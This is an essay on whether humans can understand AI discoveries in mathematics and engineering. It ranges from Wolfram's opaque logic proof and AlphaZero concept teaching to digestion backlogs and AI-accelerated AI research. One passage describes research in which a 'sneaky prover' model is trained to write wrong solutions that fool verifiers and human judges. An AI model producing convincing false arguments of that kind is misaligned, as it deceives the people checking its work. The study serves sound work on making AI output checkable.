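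In a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, Kurt Gödel asked how quickly a machine could decide whether a statement has a proof of n symbols. He wrote that if the time grew only in proportion to n or n², machines could replace the mental work of mathematicians on yes-or-no questions, apart from choosing axioms. His question is close to the P versus NP problem, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Nearly all computer scientists think the answer is no. Buss argues against Gödel's optimism on similar grounds, saying that mathematics seems inherently difficult for humans and machines, even when they work together.

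If Gödel's fast method existed, it would help people understand proofs as well as find them. A machine could search for a proof of at most a million symbols, then half a million, and keep adjusting the limit until it found the shortest. The shortest proof isn't always the clearest, but it would be a good place to start. If no such method exists, we often won't be able to tell whether a long machine proof could be shorter. We can still show that a proof was needlessly long by finding a shorter one, as Claude and a few people did with the Riemann proof.

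The same limits apply to designs, because "this program never crashes" is also a mathematical statement, and its shortest proof may be enormous. But if engineers can't establish that one program is safe, they can write a different one that does the same job and is easier to analyze. Mathematicians don't have this option when they want to settle a particular question, such as whether the Riemann hypothesis is true.

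### Processes with no shortcut

You can find the sum of the first thousand odd numbers without adding them up. It is 1,000², and the square of dots shows why. Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and the founder of a mathematical software company, claims that many processes have no such shortcut, and that the only way to find out what they do is to run them step by step. He calls this *computational irreducibility*.

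Wolfram's standard examples are cellular automata, which are grids of coloured cells that change according to a simple rule about their neighbours. *Who Can Understand the Proof?* (January 2025) shows several patterns that survive for exactly 100 steps and then die out. People can begin to explain how a few of them work, but for most, he thinks, no one can give any explanation for why they last 100 steps.

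He suspects that some theorems are like this too, and his main example is one he found himself in 2000. Write a · b for "not both a and b". All of elementary logic can be expressed with this one operation. Wolfram's theorem is that all its laws follow from a single equation:

((a · b) · c) · (a · ((a · c) · a)) = c

You can check that the equation holds by trying all eight ways of making a, b and c true or false. If all three are true, for example, the left side comes out true, as it should. Showing that every other law follows from this equation is harder. Even a · b = b · a, which is obvious from the meaning of "not both", is very hard to derive from the equation alone.

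Wolfram's software proved the theorem in 307 steps, including 104 to prove that a · b = b · a. Each step combines two earlier equations into a new one. If each step could use only the original equation, those 104 steps would become 83,314, and an expression near the middle would have 63,245 symbols. Wolfram says that in 25 years neither he nor anyone else has made much progress in understanding the proof.

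He tried several ways to make it intelligible:

- **New notation.** He looked for combinations of symbols that occur often enough to deserve a name. Naming them hardly shortened the proof.
- **Landmarks.** He had the software prove 1,341 small theorems from the same equation, and found 49 intermediate results that occur in every proof. When he allowed himself to assume all 49, the proof of a · b = b · a shrank to 51 intermediate results but was no easier to follow.
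- **Other provers.** Some other programs could also prove the theorem, but their proofs were much the same and usually a little longer.
- **Language models.** Asked for a proof, one model assumed that (a · b) · c = a · (b · c), which is false for this operation. Given the finished proof to explain, the models typically wrote a general essay and then repeated what they had been given.

This is a better candidate for an incomprehensible proof than the 17-million-line Riemann proof. It fits on about 30 pages and still makes no sense to people, so its length can't be the whole problem.

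However, Wolfram hasn't shown that the proof is irreducible. He infers this from failed attempts to simplify it, and the language models he tried in January 2025 came well before the ones that solved famous problems in 2026. His software can also miss shorter proofs. When he generated every equation that can be reached in two ordinary substitutions, the software usually used four steps to prove one. A proof with half as many steps might not be any clearer, but we can't assume the known proof is the best possible.

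Wolfram also gives the case against his own view. Algebraists once needed complex numbers to find the real solutions of cubic equations, even though the imaginary parts cancel in the end. Someone may find a similar indirect approach to his theorem. Mathematicians have usually found such ideas eventually, though sometimes after centuries. He adds that this record is partly self-fulfilling, because mathematicians tend to lose interest in areas where nobody finds a unifying idea.

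If Wolfram is right that his theorem "just happens to be true", there is no explanation for anyone to grasp, and a program that runs through all 83,314 steps wouldn't understand anything about it that we can't. Irreducibility would then limit how much of mathematics anyone can understand, without giving AI an advantage over us.

### Are some ideas closed to human minds?

In 1989, the philosopher Colin McGinn argued more directly that a mind can be *cognitively closed* to something. If a mind's ways of forming concepts can't produce the ones a theory needs, that mind can never understand the theory. A dog, for example, will never learn what a prime number is. McGinn thought humans were similarly unable to understand how brains produce consciousness.

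The astrophysicist Martin Rees suggests something similar about physics. Just as a chimpanzee can't understand quantum theory, there may be aspects of reality that our brains can't understand. If McGinn or Rees is right, some results could be impossible for humans to understand, even in principle.

The physicist David Deutsch rejects this possibility because he thinks people are *universal explainers*, who can understand anything that can be explained. An online discussion, *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI*, quotes his reply to Rees from *The Beginning of Infinity*. He argues that if our brains lack only speed and memory, computers can make up the difference, as pencil and paper have done for centuries. The alternative is that we lack something that no added speed or memory could supply. Deutsch thinks this amounts to saying that the world can't be explained, and he compares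 it to believing in the supernatural.

In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, David Deutsch considers whether some minds might have special hardware for certain ideas. He argues that such hardware would still be a kind of computer, so an artificial device could compute the same signals and pass them to the rest of the brain. A person without that hardware could therefore have it added.

The second half of Deutsch's reply to Rees seems hasty. A chimpanzee's failure to understand quantum theory isn't supernatural, and a world that only some minds can explain is still explicable. Deutsch could answer that chimpanzees can't create explanations at all, whereas humans jumped to being able to explain everything. But one participant in the online discussion points out that we can't independently confirm this, because if there were something humans couldn't think of, we wouldn't be able to think of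 it. McGinn's side has a similar problem, since nobody can describe an idea that is closed to us and then show that no human understands it.

Deutsch's argument from speed and memory is stronger. He concedes in the interview that both are real limits. Some versions of the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a list of cities, would take us longer than the age of the universe to solve. But he treats this as a shortage that more hardware can fix.

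In his essay, Aaronson illustrates how much such a shortage can matter by comparing reading a 400-page book with reading *every possible* 400-page book. In principle the two tasks differ only in quantity, but the gap is so large that we might as well call it a difference in kind.

He also shows how little it can mean to say that something is possible given enough memory. Suppose two people never exchange more than 10²⁰ bits in conversation. A table could then list every possible partial conversation with a sensible next reply, and a program that only looked up replies in it could talk like a person. The table is finite, so the program is possible in principle, but the table would be far too large to fit in the observable universe. The same worry applies to Deutsch's universality. Given unlimited time and paper, you could follow the steps of any program by hand, but not necessarily in a human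 lifetime.

A person can follow every step without understanding the result. One participant in the discussion says that with an endless notebook he could probably calculate a value of the Ackermann function, a close relative of Boolos's f, but couldn't make any sense of the result. Conversely, anyone who has followed the short version of Boolos's argument understands why domino f(5, 5) falls, even though nobody will ever write that number out.

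Aaronson suggests that it is more useful to judge knowledge by whether someone can answer a large range of questions in a reasonable amount of time, as we do when we ask whether someone knows Spanish. Knowing a fact in one form may not be enough. You can quickly confirm that 43 × 37 = 1,591, because it is 40² − 3², but you may be stuck if asked for the prime factors of 1,591. By this standard, someone who needs ten years with the files to answer each question about a proof doesn't understand it, even if every answer is correct.

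What counts as human ability also depends on which tools we allow. Aaronson asks why pencil and paper should be acceptable if a computer is not. Deutsch would allow both, and even brain extensions that make us think as fast as any machine. Another participant in the discussion accepts that a gradually enhanced version of himself might come to understand anything. But that enhanced version might not be able to explain it to him as he is now, just as he couldn't have explained advanced mathematics to himself in kindergarten.

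If Deutsch is right, humans can in principle understand anything an AI can explain, but a great deal could still be out of reach in practice for people with ordinary brains and lifespans.

### The air conditioner in the eleventh century

In *Cognitive uncontainability*, an article on the website Arbital, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2015) says he thinks a sufficiently advanced AI could find solutions we wouldn't recognise as good, for reasons unrelated to speed or memory. His example is people in the eleventh century who are asked how to cool a house. They might suggest running cold river water over its surfaces, and they would understand anyone else who suggested it. But if they were shown a sketch of an air conditioner, without a demonstration or explanation, they wouldn't recognise it as a good solution because they wouldn't know the facts that make it work.

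A companion article, *Strong uncontainability*, uses the tenth century instead and names some of the missing facts. One is the relation between pressure and temperature. An air conditioner compresses a gas, which heats it, and releases that heat outdoors. The gas then expands and becomes cold enough to cool the room. Another missing fact is that electricity can drive the compressor.

The argument shows that people can have a complete design in front of them and still misjudge it. Thompson's evolved circuit is a small-scale example, because an engineer looking only at the wiring would probably have removed an essential cell.

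Yudkowsky's air conditioner example doesn't show that anyone is unable to understand the design. The people in it fail because Yudkowsky doesn't let anyone explain the machine or switch it on. If you compressed some air in front of an eleventh-century metalworker and let him feel the heat, he could start learning the physics right away. Electricity would take longer. For him the air conditioner is *not yet understood*, because he lacks physics that somebody could teach him.

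The companion article argues that we shouldn't assume we are the first generation to know the true laws of nature, since people in the tenth century couldn't anticipate the twentieth. That is a good reason to expect surprises, but it also suggests that we could understand them, because people with the same kind of brain as those in the tenth century later discovered refrigeration and taught it to their apprentices.

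The room for such surprises depends on the subject. According to the same article, we know chemistry so well that even an arbitrarily intelligent agent shouldn't be able to turn lead into gold using ordinary chemical reagents. We understand human psychology much less well, so an AI might find ways to influence people that we wouldn't recognise as effective beforehand. In mathematics, an AI can't use unknown laws to get a formal proof accepted, because the rules and permitted axioms are fixed in advance. A design program that works entirely in a simulator can't use unknown laws either.

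The harder case is a machine whose principles we couldn't grasp even after seeing it work and hearing the best possible explanation. A chimpanzee is in that position with an air conditioner. The companion article lists this possibility as an open question, separate from the argument about the tenth century. We would have evidence for it if an AI kept producing working devices and explained them as well as it could, but able people who had years to study the explanations couldn't predict what a modified device would do.

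## Can people learn what machines have found?

People can sometimes learn what machines have found. Chess grandmasters have picked up new ideas from a program that taught itself the game, and mathematicians explained some of the AI proofs of 2026 within days. It is less clear that people can keep up. If results arrive faster than experts can work through them, most will stay unexplained, even if people could understand any one of them.

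### What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a chess program from Google DeepMind, reached superhuman strength by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* nevertheless reports finding many human chess concepts in its neural network. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people don't.

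When AlphaZero evaluates a position, one layer of its network produces 16,384 numbers. The researchers treated a concept as a set of weights, one for each number in a layer. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present. To find a concept, they compared the line of play AlphaZero chose with lines it considered and rejected. A computer then searched for weights that give the chosen line the higher score at every step, keeping the weights as small as possible so that most would be zero.

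Suppose there were only three numbers, and they were 2, 5, 1 after the chosen move and 3, 1, 1 after a rejected one. The weights 0, 1, 0 give the moves scores of 5 and 1, so the second number is enough to distinguish them. That number may represent something AlphaZero selects for, such as a well-placed queen.

It may also stand for something every chess player knows, or for a quirk of one position. The researchers therefore narrowed down the candidates:

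1. They used only positions where two versions of AlphaZero from late in its training disagreed about the best move. The versions were 75 rating points apart, so the stronger one should score about 61% against the other.
2. They tried to teach each concept to a much earlier version, which chose the same move as the final AlphaZero in less than a fifth of the test positions. It trained on some examples of the concept and then had to handle new ones. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts.
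3. They checked whether they could build each remaining concept more accurately from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in human games. This removed 27.1% of what was left.

About 17 in every 1,000 concepts remained. The researchers then recruited four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, and gave each of them three or four concepts to learn. The grandmasters first solved a set of puzzles, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

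| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 of 52 (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). They did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first attacked with the bishop, which provoked Black into pushing a pawn, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. This seemingly pointless detour weakens Black's king, so a few moves later White can give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still stand better. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice loses.

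A club player can follow this once someone points it out. It is harder to say what the puzzle has in common with other puzzles for the same concept. Schut and colleagues offer a description but warn that it may not capture the whole idea, so the grandmasters may have learned to use a concept that nobody can yet fully put into words.

Because the final puzzles were new, the grandmasters couldn't just repeat moves they had seen. But they may have learned something more general, such as looking harder for strange moves. The researchers think this is less likely with such experienced players. They had tested their AI student for a similar problem by training it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, which helped it much less. They didn't run this comparison with the grandmasters.

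Schut, Tomašev and colleagues call their study a proof of concept because it had only four participants. The abstract of their 2023 preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, described AlphaZero's knowledge as "ultimately not beyond human grasp". The published abstract leaves this out, which seems right because the researchers kept only concepts that a weaker network could learn. The study therefore can't show whether AlphaZero also has concepts that nobody could teach.

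### Did Go players understand or copy?

The board game Go provides a much larger record. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, with moves that surprised him and the commentators. Professionals later began training with strong programs.

*Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. It compared the win rate after each player's move with the win rate after a superhuman program's choice, generating 58 billion alternative game patterns to do so. If White's chance of winning is 55% after the player's move and 58% after the program's choice, for example, the player's move was three percentage points worse.

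Shin and colleagues found that professional Go players made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs arrived. The players also made more moves that were absent from earlier recorded games, and these moves became associated with better decisions.

This shows that people's play improved, but not that they understood why the new moves were good. A professional who memorises an opening from a program will play new and strong moves, and needs to understand the opening only when the opponent does something the program didn't show. The researchers suggest that the programs may have encouraged players to abandon traditional strategies and explore. Players probably did some memorising and some exploring, and a better test would compare their moves after an opponent had left the memorised line.

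In chess, too, grandmasters can often tell that a computer's sequence of moves is good but not why, according to a participant in the online discussion *Tao's Rule of Thumb (which applies very well to software)*. A player can still win a game by copying the moves, whereas a mathematician who copies out a proof without understanding it learns only that the theorem is true.

In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) ask whether mathematics is about to be "solved" in the way many people say chess and Go have been. The comparison is misleading in one respect, because chess players have the same board and goal every time, whereas mathematicians also choose their questions. Mathematicians often find their next question by understanding the last answer.

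### Training a model to be easier to check

The grandmasters had to work out AlphaZero's ideas from examples. Another approach is to train an AI system to give answers that people can follow. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, did this with language models playing three roles:

- A small *verifier* learns to predict whether a solution is correct.
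- A *helpful prover* learns to write correct solutions that the verifier accepts.
- A *sneaky prover* learns to write wrong solutions that the verifier accepts.

The researchers repeated the training in rounds. The sneaky prover found arguments that fooled the verifier, the verifier learned to catch them, and the helpful prover had to write solutions that the improved verifier could still follow. During training, the helpful prover got more answers right and the verifier became harder to fool.

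The researchers then asked people to judge the solutions in limited time. Although the provers had trained only against a small model, people became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions as training went on, and worse at judging the sneaky prover's. The same training can therefore produce a clear argument or a convincing false one, depending on what the developer rewards.

A model may solve fewer problems if its answers have to be clear as well as correct. Mathematicians can avoid this trade-off by having one model find a proof without regard for readability and another rewrite it, while Lean checks that the new version still proves the theorem. Anthropic's researchers did much the same when they used Claude to produce the 300,000-line version of the Riemann proof.

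The experiment measured whether people could tell right solutions from wrong ones, which Lean already does for formal proofs. It didn't measure whether they understood why a solution worked.

### Digesting a proof

In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, an essay dated 18 August 2026, Tao describes the stages of what mathematicians want when they solve a problem. Someone has to find a proof, verify it and write it up clearly. Other mathematicians then have to digest it and build on it. Finally, the result enters the textbooks, often in a more general form and with a better proof. Tao considers this last stage the slowest and most valuable, and notes that AI models themselves learned from the theories it produced.

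For most of history, anyone who found a proof had usually done much of the later work too, because they had to understand the problem to solve it. So mathematicians could reward proofs and get the rest as well. AI breaks this link between finding a proof and understanding the problem. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says AI drives idea generation cost to near zero* reports that mathematicians can then lose new ideas, as well as the expertise and the record of dead ends that come from finding a proof slowly.

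Tao ranked the results of 20 November from the readable proof about fluids without viscosity to the Lean-only Riemann proof, with the Navier–Stokes proof in between. He thought the strategy of the Navier–Stokes proof was broadly clear, because it followed a route that experts had expected to work. The proof starts from a calculated approximate solution, in which the fluid repeats the same pattern at smaller and smaller scales, and then shows that an exact solution lies close to it. This argument still had to be written up properly.

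Tao thinks AI has a mixed record so far at explaining proofs. Its spelling and grammar are nearly perfect, but it often spends pages on trivial steps and passes quickly over the new idea. He expects it to improve, but worries that more polished writing could hide which steps are hard. When a human author struggles with a step, the text usually shows signs of it, such as an unusually careful lemma or a change of notation, and the reader knows to slow down. If AI makes every step look equally easy, the proof may be hard to learn from, even if it is pleasant to read.

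As a young man, Tao covered a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain with frustrated notes. He learned how Bourgain thought by struggling through such papers, and he later sought them out. This is the experience of one exceptionally talented mathematician, and it may not be a good guide to how others learn. Some students might give up and learn nothing from the difficulty. Still, his experience suggests judging an explanation as the chess researchers did, by giving readers a new problem afterwards instead of asking whether they found it clear.

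Mathematicians have digested some results very quickly. TagTeam, a site that archives blog feeds, lists a 21 July post by Tao digesting the Jacobian counterexample, which had been released two days earlier. In a post of 6 August about another counterexample, he offers only "a partial digestion". Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann* reports that OpenAI's October proof of a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis was 49 pages long, and that a few weeks later Maksym Radziwiłł said he could summarise the argument in half a page.

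AI is also helping with the explanations. According to Techno-Science, Rubinstein used Claude, Codex and Gemini to write his account of the Riemann proof. The 22 November version was already 265 pages long, but several intermediate results still lacked a readable proof.

### When does the backlog grow?

Suppose AI produces R results a year that are worth understanding, each takes d person-years to understand, and E experts work on this full time. Understanding a year's results then takes R × d person-years, so people fall behind whenever R × d is greater than E.

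*Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) counts 372 open problems in OpenAI's October release. As an illustration, suppose that many results arrived every year, each took half a person-year to understand, and 100 experts were available. The experts could understand 200 results a year, so the backlog would grow by 172 a year and reach 860 after five years.

The table shows what happens next if AI changes d or R, still with 100 experts.

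| | R | d | Person-years needed | Results digested per year | Change in backlog per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 372 | 0.5 | 186 | 200 | +172 |
| AI halves the work of digestion | 372 | 0.25 | 93 | 400 | −28 |
| AI cuts it to a fifth | 372 | 0.1 | 37.2 | 1,000 | −628 |
| Discovery also speeds up tenfold | 3,720 | 0.1 | 372 | 1,000 | +2,720 |

Halving d stops the backlog from growing, but clearing the 860 old results would take about 31 years. Cutting d to a fifth clears them in less than a year and a half. If discovery then becomes ten times faster, the experts fall behind more quickly than they did at the start.

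The outcome therefore depends on whether AI gets better at explaining as quickly as it gets better at discovering. If R doubles every year and d halves, the number of experts needed stays the same. But d probably can't keep halving. If a person needs at least a week with each result, or about a fiftieth of a working year, however good the explanation is, then 100 experts can digest at most 5,000 results a year. Tao gives a reason to expect such a limit, which is that authors and their tools can't make the rest of the community accept and absorb a result.

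The model leaves out some things that make the backlog worse. Experts aren't interchangeable, so number theorists can't clear a backlog in fluid dynamics. Most experts also teach and do their own research.

It also leaves out some factors that help. One explanation can cover many results, as when the idea behind the Jacobian counterexample gave counterexamples in every dimension above two. Mathematicians can also ignore dull results, as they already do with many papers written by people.

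There are already signs of a backlog. Tao writes that a database of problems posed by Paul Erdős contains dozens of AI-generated proofs, many of which no expert has volunteered to vouch for. Some of the people who submitted them said they weren't qualified to judge them. *Calabi-Yau at 50* reports that in November mathematicians were still trying to digest OpenAI's October release.

AI companies could reduce d by doing more of the explaining themselves. In *This is normal bad work*, Huiberts (2026) argues that anyone who proves a theorem should explain the proof to the field, including which steps are new and which are well known. She criticises OpenAI for failing to credit ideas properly and for spreading 372 results over 719 files. If OpenAI had met her standard, its staff would have done work that hundreds of readers now have to do separately.

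Universities and prize committees could increase E by rewarding people who explain results. A commenter on David Bessis's essay about the "theorem economy" notes that mathematics has few large prizes or prestigious careers for anything except proving theorems. This made sense while proofs were scarce. In *If math is more than proof*, Sanderson (2026) proposes giving new and compelling "motivated explanations" the kind of academic credit that proofs of open problems have received. A young mathematician who spent a year understanding and explaining an AI proof could then hope to be hired for that work.

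### If machines proved everything

Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, has imagined an extreme case in which superintelligent AIs have stored every possible proof in a library. A human visitor can read any book but can never add a new proof. Scientific American describes the thought experiment in *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*.

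In the backlog model, R is now unlimited, and nobody could digest more than a tiny part of the library. But most of it wouldn't be worth digesting, since it would include a proof that 7,919 + 6 = 7,925 and endless others like it. Visitors would still have to decide which questions matter, find the books that answer them and understand what they read. Much mathematical work is already like this, since most mathematicians spend more time learning other people's theorems than proving new ones.

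Litt told Scientific American that, thanks to AI tools, he expects to be doing the best work of his life in five years. That is plausible for someone who already knows which questions to ask. It is less clear how a student would learn which questions to ask by reading, because people have so far learned this largely by trying to prove things.

The library also assumes that people can read the books, which they can't in *Catching Crumbs From The Table* (2024), a blog's reprint of a story from Nature. The story (Chiang, 2000) takes the form of an editorial in a fictional scientific journal that last received a report of original research 25 years earlier. People with enhanced minds, called metahumans, now do all the leading science. According to a passage quoted in Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Ted Chiang*, they share their findings through "digital neural transfer", which ordinary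 humans can't use, so the journals are left with second-hand accounts in human language. Human scientists spend their time interpreting what the metahumans have done.

Chiang's metahumans no longer write for human readers, and humans couldn't read their original work even if they had access to it. AI systems still write for human readers, and anyone can inspect a proof in Lean. Outsiders often can't see how the model found the proof because, as Tao points out, companies keep that reasoning secret. The companies could publish more of it.

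In Chiang's editorial, human research is still worth continuing because it might lead to a treatment that lets people upgrade their minds gradually until they catch up with the metahumans, who might never think to look for one. The editorial ends with a reminder that the people who invented the technology behind the metahumans were no smarter than its readers.

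## Does success in mathematics mean that AI will outrun engineers?

Success in mathematics makes it more likely that AI will outrun engineers, but mainly in work that a computer can test quickly and reliably. As of early December 2026, AI had a much weaker record where a test takes months or where people have to judge whether a result is good. Even if AI outruns engineers, they may still be able to understand its designs.

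### The canary argument

Yudkowsky says that for three decades people had named solving the Riemann hypothesis as the early warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. Zvi, who quotes him, adds that with earlier results one could reasonably ask whether AI was solving famous problems that happened to be easy for machines. It is harder to say this about a problem that people chose in advance.

Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, goes further. Hindustan Times' *Meta’s AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals* reports his view that AI had enough raw intelligence for everyday engineering by late 2024, when models excelled at the AIME, a school mathematics competition. He thinks models have since lacked only know-how and context in other fields. He believes the Riemann proof shows that AI has now passed the intellectual difficulty of nearly every major field, and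 he expects AI to automate all of AI research.

To get from the proof to engineers being left behind by machines they can't follow, you need three claims:

1. An AI that can prove the Riemann hypothesis can also master other tasks that have a definite test.
2. Engineering consists largely of such tasks.
3. People won't be able to follow the designs that result.

Yudkowsky's main worry needs only the first, because he thinks that building better AI has a definite test.

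Choosing the problem in advance rules out cherry-picking, but it doesn't show that the problem measures ability in other fields. Timothy B. Lee of Understanding AI can imagine AI models solving the toughest mathematical problems but struggling to plan a wedding. Alpöge also chose the approach to the Riemann proof, so the proof doesn't show what Claude could have done alone.

The proof came much earlier than forecasters had predicted. A week before, the forecast on the site Metaculus was around 2035, and a month before that, Tao had suggested 2050. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, had given a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year. These errors are a good reason to distrust confident predictions that AI will be slow in other fields, but they are weaker evidence about whether skill in mathematics carries over to those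 fields.

There is better evidence for the first claim. AlphaZero mastered only board games, but many recent mathematical results came from general-purpose language models. Castelvecchi (2026), in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*, noted in May that these models had no special mathematical training. In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that the company's models began to make significant progress in both mathematics and cybersecurity once their training reached a certain quality. According to the Russian technology site The Geek, he added that the developers had not known which abilities would appear.

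Cryptography may be the first practical field to be affected. Much of today's encryption relies on problems, such as factoring very large numbers, that are hard to solve but whose solutions are easy to check. In early December, American security agencies issued a joint statement on recent advances in cryptography. Eight companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, joined the government in urging a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand even quantum computers. In *AI #197*, Zvi took this as a warning about what AI will be able to crack, but the details were still unclear on 4 December. Replacing a code that a single successful attack can break means changing software and hardware all over the world.

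The same newsletter contains a small piece of evidence against Wang. Zvi judged OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra to be very intelligent but less useful in many ways than earlier models. That is only one user's impression, but it suggests that models can become more intelligent while becoming less useful.

### Mathematics has an unusually good checker

Suppose an AI system solves a hard problem once in every thousand attempts. If a program can check each attempt using almost no computing time and never accepts a wrong one, 3,000 attempts give the system a 95% chance of finding a correct answer. Mathematicians use Lean in roughly this way. According to Hindustan Times, a model may propose thousands of flawed arguments, but mathematicians accept only arguments that pass the check.

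Now suppose the attempts are designs for a new battery, and each takes a week to build and test. A laboratory that tested one at a time would need about 58 years to get through 3,000. If the test wrongly passed 1% of the bad designs, it would pass about 30 bad ones along with three good ones. The engineers would need a better test to tell them apart.

A good checker also makes very long arguments possible. If an AI gets each step right 99% of the time, a 1,000-step argument has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of being free of mistakes. With Lean, the system can find out at once which step failed and retry it.

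The strongest reason to doubt that success in mathematics will carry over to engineering is that real-world tasks don't fit well into training with an automatic checker. In this kind of training, developers reward a model whenever its answer passes the check. In an interview with Patel, the mathematics educator Grant Sanderson discusses why real-world tasks are a poor fit, and how it can take a century to find out whether a new concept was a good one.

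How easily engineers can test their work varies a lot. Programmers can run thousands of tests in minutes, but nobody can quickly test whether a bridge will last for eighty years. Programs that designed antennas and gravitational-wave detectors had simulators to score the designs. But a simulator can model the world inaccurately, and a test suite can miss errors, as Bun's did.

Defector proposes a scale from deductive fields, where reasoning alone settles a question, to inductive ones, where settling it takes evidence from the world. Theoretical computer science is deductive, like pure mathematics, and AI produced a string of major results there soon after those in pure mathematics. In physics, an OpenAI researcher used 400 million tokens (the short chunks of text that a language model processes) without arriving at a realistic quantum theory of gravity. That is weak evidence, because it is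 one failure on a problem that physicists haven't solved either. But Defector is right that when several theories are possible, only an experiment can decide between them.

Proof checkers can't fully explain AI's success in mathematics. In February 2026, mathematicians ran First Proof, a challenge of ten research questions whose answers they had not published. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* reports that AI models solved more than half of them. According to Castelvecchi, nearly all the solutions were in ordinary language, and Lean verified only one. So by then AI could do at least some research-level mathematics without a proof checker correcting every step. If models learned to reason well on problems with a checker, they may be able to apply that reasoning to problems without one.

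### Does AI only recombine known ideas?

In August 2026, Schneier and a co-author divided the AI results so far into two kinds. Some were counterexamples to statements that people had been trying to prove, such as the Jacobian conjecture. The others applied known techniques to problems where experts hadn't thought of using them, as in the unit distance proof. They argued that an expert in algebraic number theory who set out to disprove the unit distance conjecture would probably have succeeded, but no such expert had a reason to try. None of the results required an extensive new theory. According to The Algorithmic Bridge, Noam Brown of OpenAI agreed that the company's model wasn't building new branches of mathematics.

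The autumn's results overtook several of the sceptical claims that people made in 2026:

- In April, Tao described AI models as very good at finding "low-hanging fruit". Nobody would call the Navier–Stokes proof or the Riemann proof that.
- In May, Thang Luong of Google DeepMind told Castelvecchi that a hundred-page proof was not yet within the models' capabilities. OpenAI released its 166-page proof less than four months later.
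- In August, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said the Riemann hypothesis was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". This may have been true at the time, but the proof came in November.

Tao also said in April that the models' successes were scattered among many unreported failures, and that point still stands. AI companies have more reason to announce the problems their models solve than the ones they don't, so outsiders don't know how often the models fail.

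It isn't yet clear whether the claim about new theory has failed too. The Riemann proof draws on decades of existing number theory, but its chain of theta lifts may be something new. If other mathematicians can use that chain to solve many more problems, it will start to look like a new theory.

In March, Tao told Patel that mathematicians value problems like the Riemann hypothesis because they are fairly sure that solving one takes a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Either he was right and Alpöge and Claude found one of these, or he was wrong and recombining known ideas was enough to solve the most famous problem in mathematics. Either way, the August argument is less reassuring than it was. That argument already included a guess that AI would become capable of truly novel mathematics "sooner rather than later".

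AI has also found things that nobody asked it to find. In October 2025, Jordan Ellenberg and four other mathematicians used AlphaEvolve to look for large values of a quantity related to shuffling cards. It wrote about 50 lines of code. Ellenberg noticed that the code shrank to about five lines when the number of cards was a power of two. This led the group to a structure made of high-dimensional cubes. Geordie Williamson, one of the five, said the structure had been "sitting there for 50 years in front of our nose". AlphaEvolve produced the structure, but people had to recognise that it was interesting.

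Whether AI can build new theory matters much less in engineering than in mathematics, because engineers mostly combine known principles, materials and parts to meet a specification. An AI that knew every technique in every field might still outrun them, even if it could only recombine what it knew.

### AI research as a test case

AI research is a useful test of the canary argument because it contains both kinds of work. A program can measure whether new code trains a model faster, but somebody also has to decide which questions are worth asking and whether the evidence answers them.

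AI does very well on the parts of engineering that can be measured. Anthropic has reported that its earlier models made a piece of training code run about 3 times as fast, and later models made it run about 52 times as fast. It also said at the time that it had not found a sustained doubling in its overall rate of progress. Both can be true because the speed of one piece of code is only a small part of what determines how fast a company improves its models.

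METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has tried to estimate the overall effect. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its February assessment of the risks from automated AI research. Among other things, METR criticised the sample size and framing of a survey of how people used the model. In July, METR looked at Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. One standard economic formula, called Cobb–Douglas, assumes that

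research output = (code)^β × (other work)^(1−β),

where β is the share of their time that researchers used to spend on coding. If β is a half and other work stays the same, eight times the code gives √8, or about 2.8 times the output. All the formulas that METR tried gave more than twice the output, provided that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. If AI writes longer code to do the same job, the true figure is lower.

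*Iron Makes Iron*, from Hyperdimensional, quotes the newest estimate, which comes from a METR study with extensive access to Anthropic. The study found that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. A few days earlier, Anthropic had told investors that AI might soon speed up its progress enough to meet the company's own definition of dramatic acceleration. These statements supersede Anthropic's earlier finding that the pace of progress had not undergone a sustained doubling.

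The METR study has critics. Anthropic removed a lot of data from the public version, and some of the gain may come from the company's rapidly growing spending on computing power. METR says it is confident that more computing power for training isn't the cause. Hyperdimensional, whose author works at OpenAI, replies that companies also use far more computing power to run the models that write code and analyse experiments.

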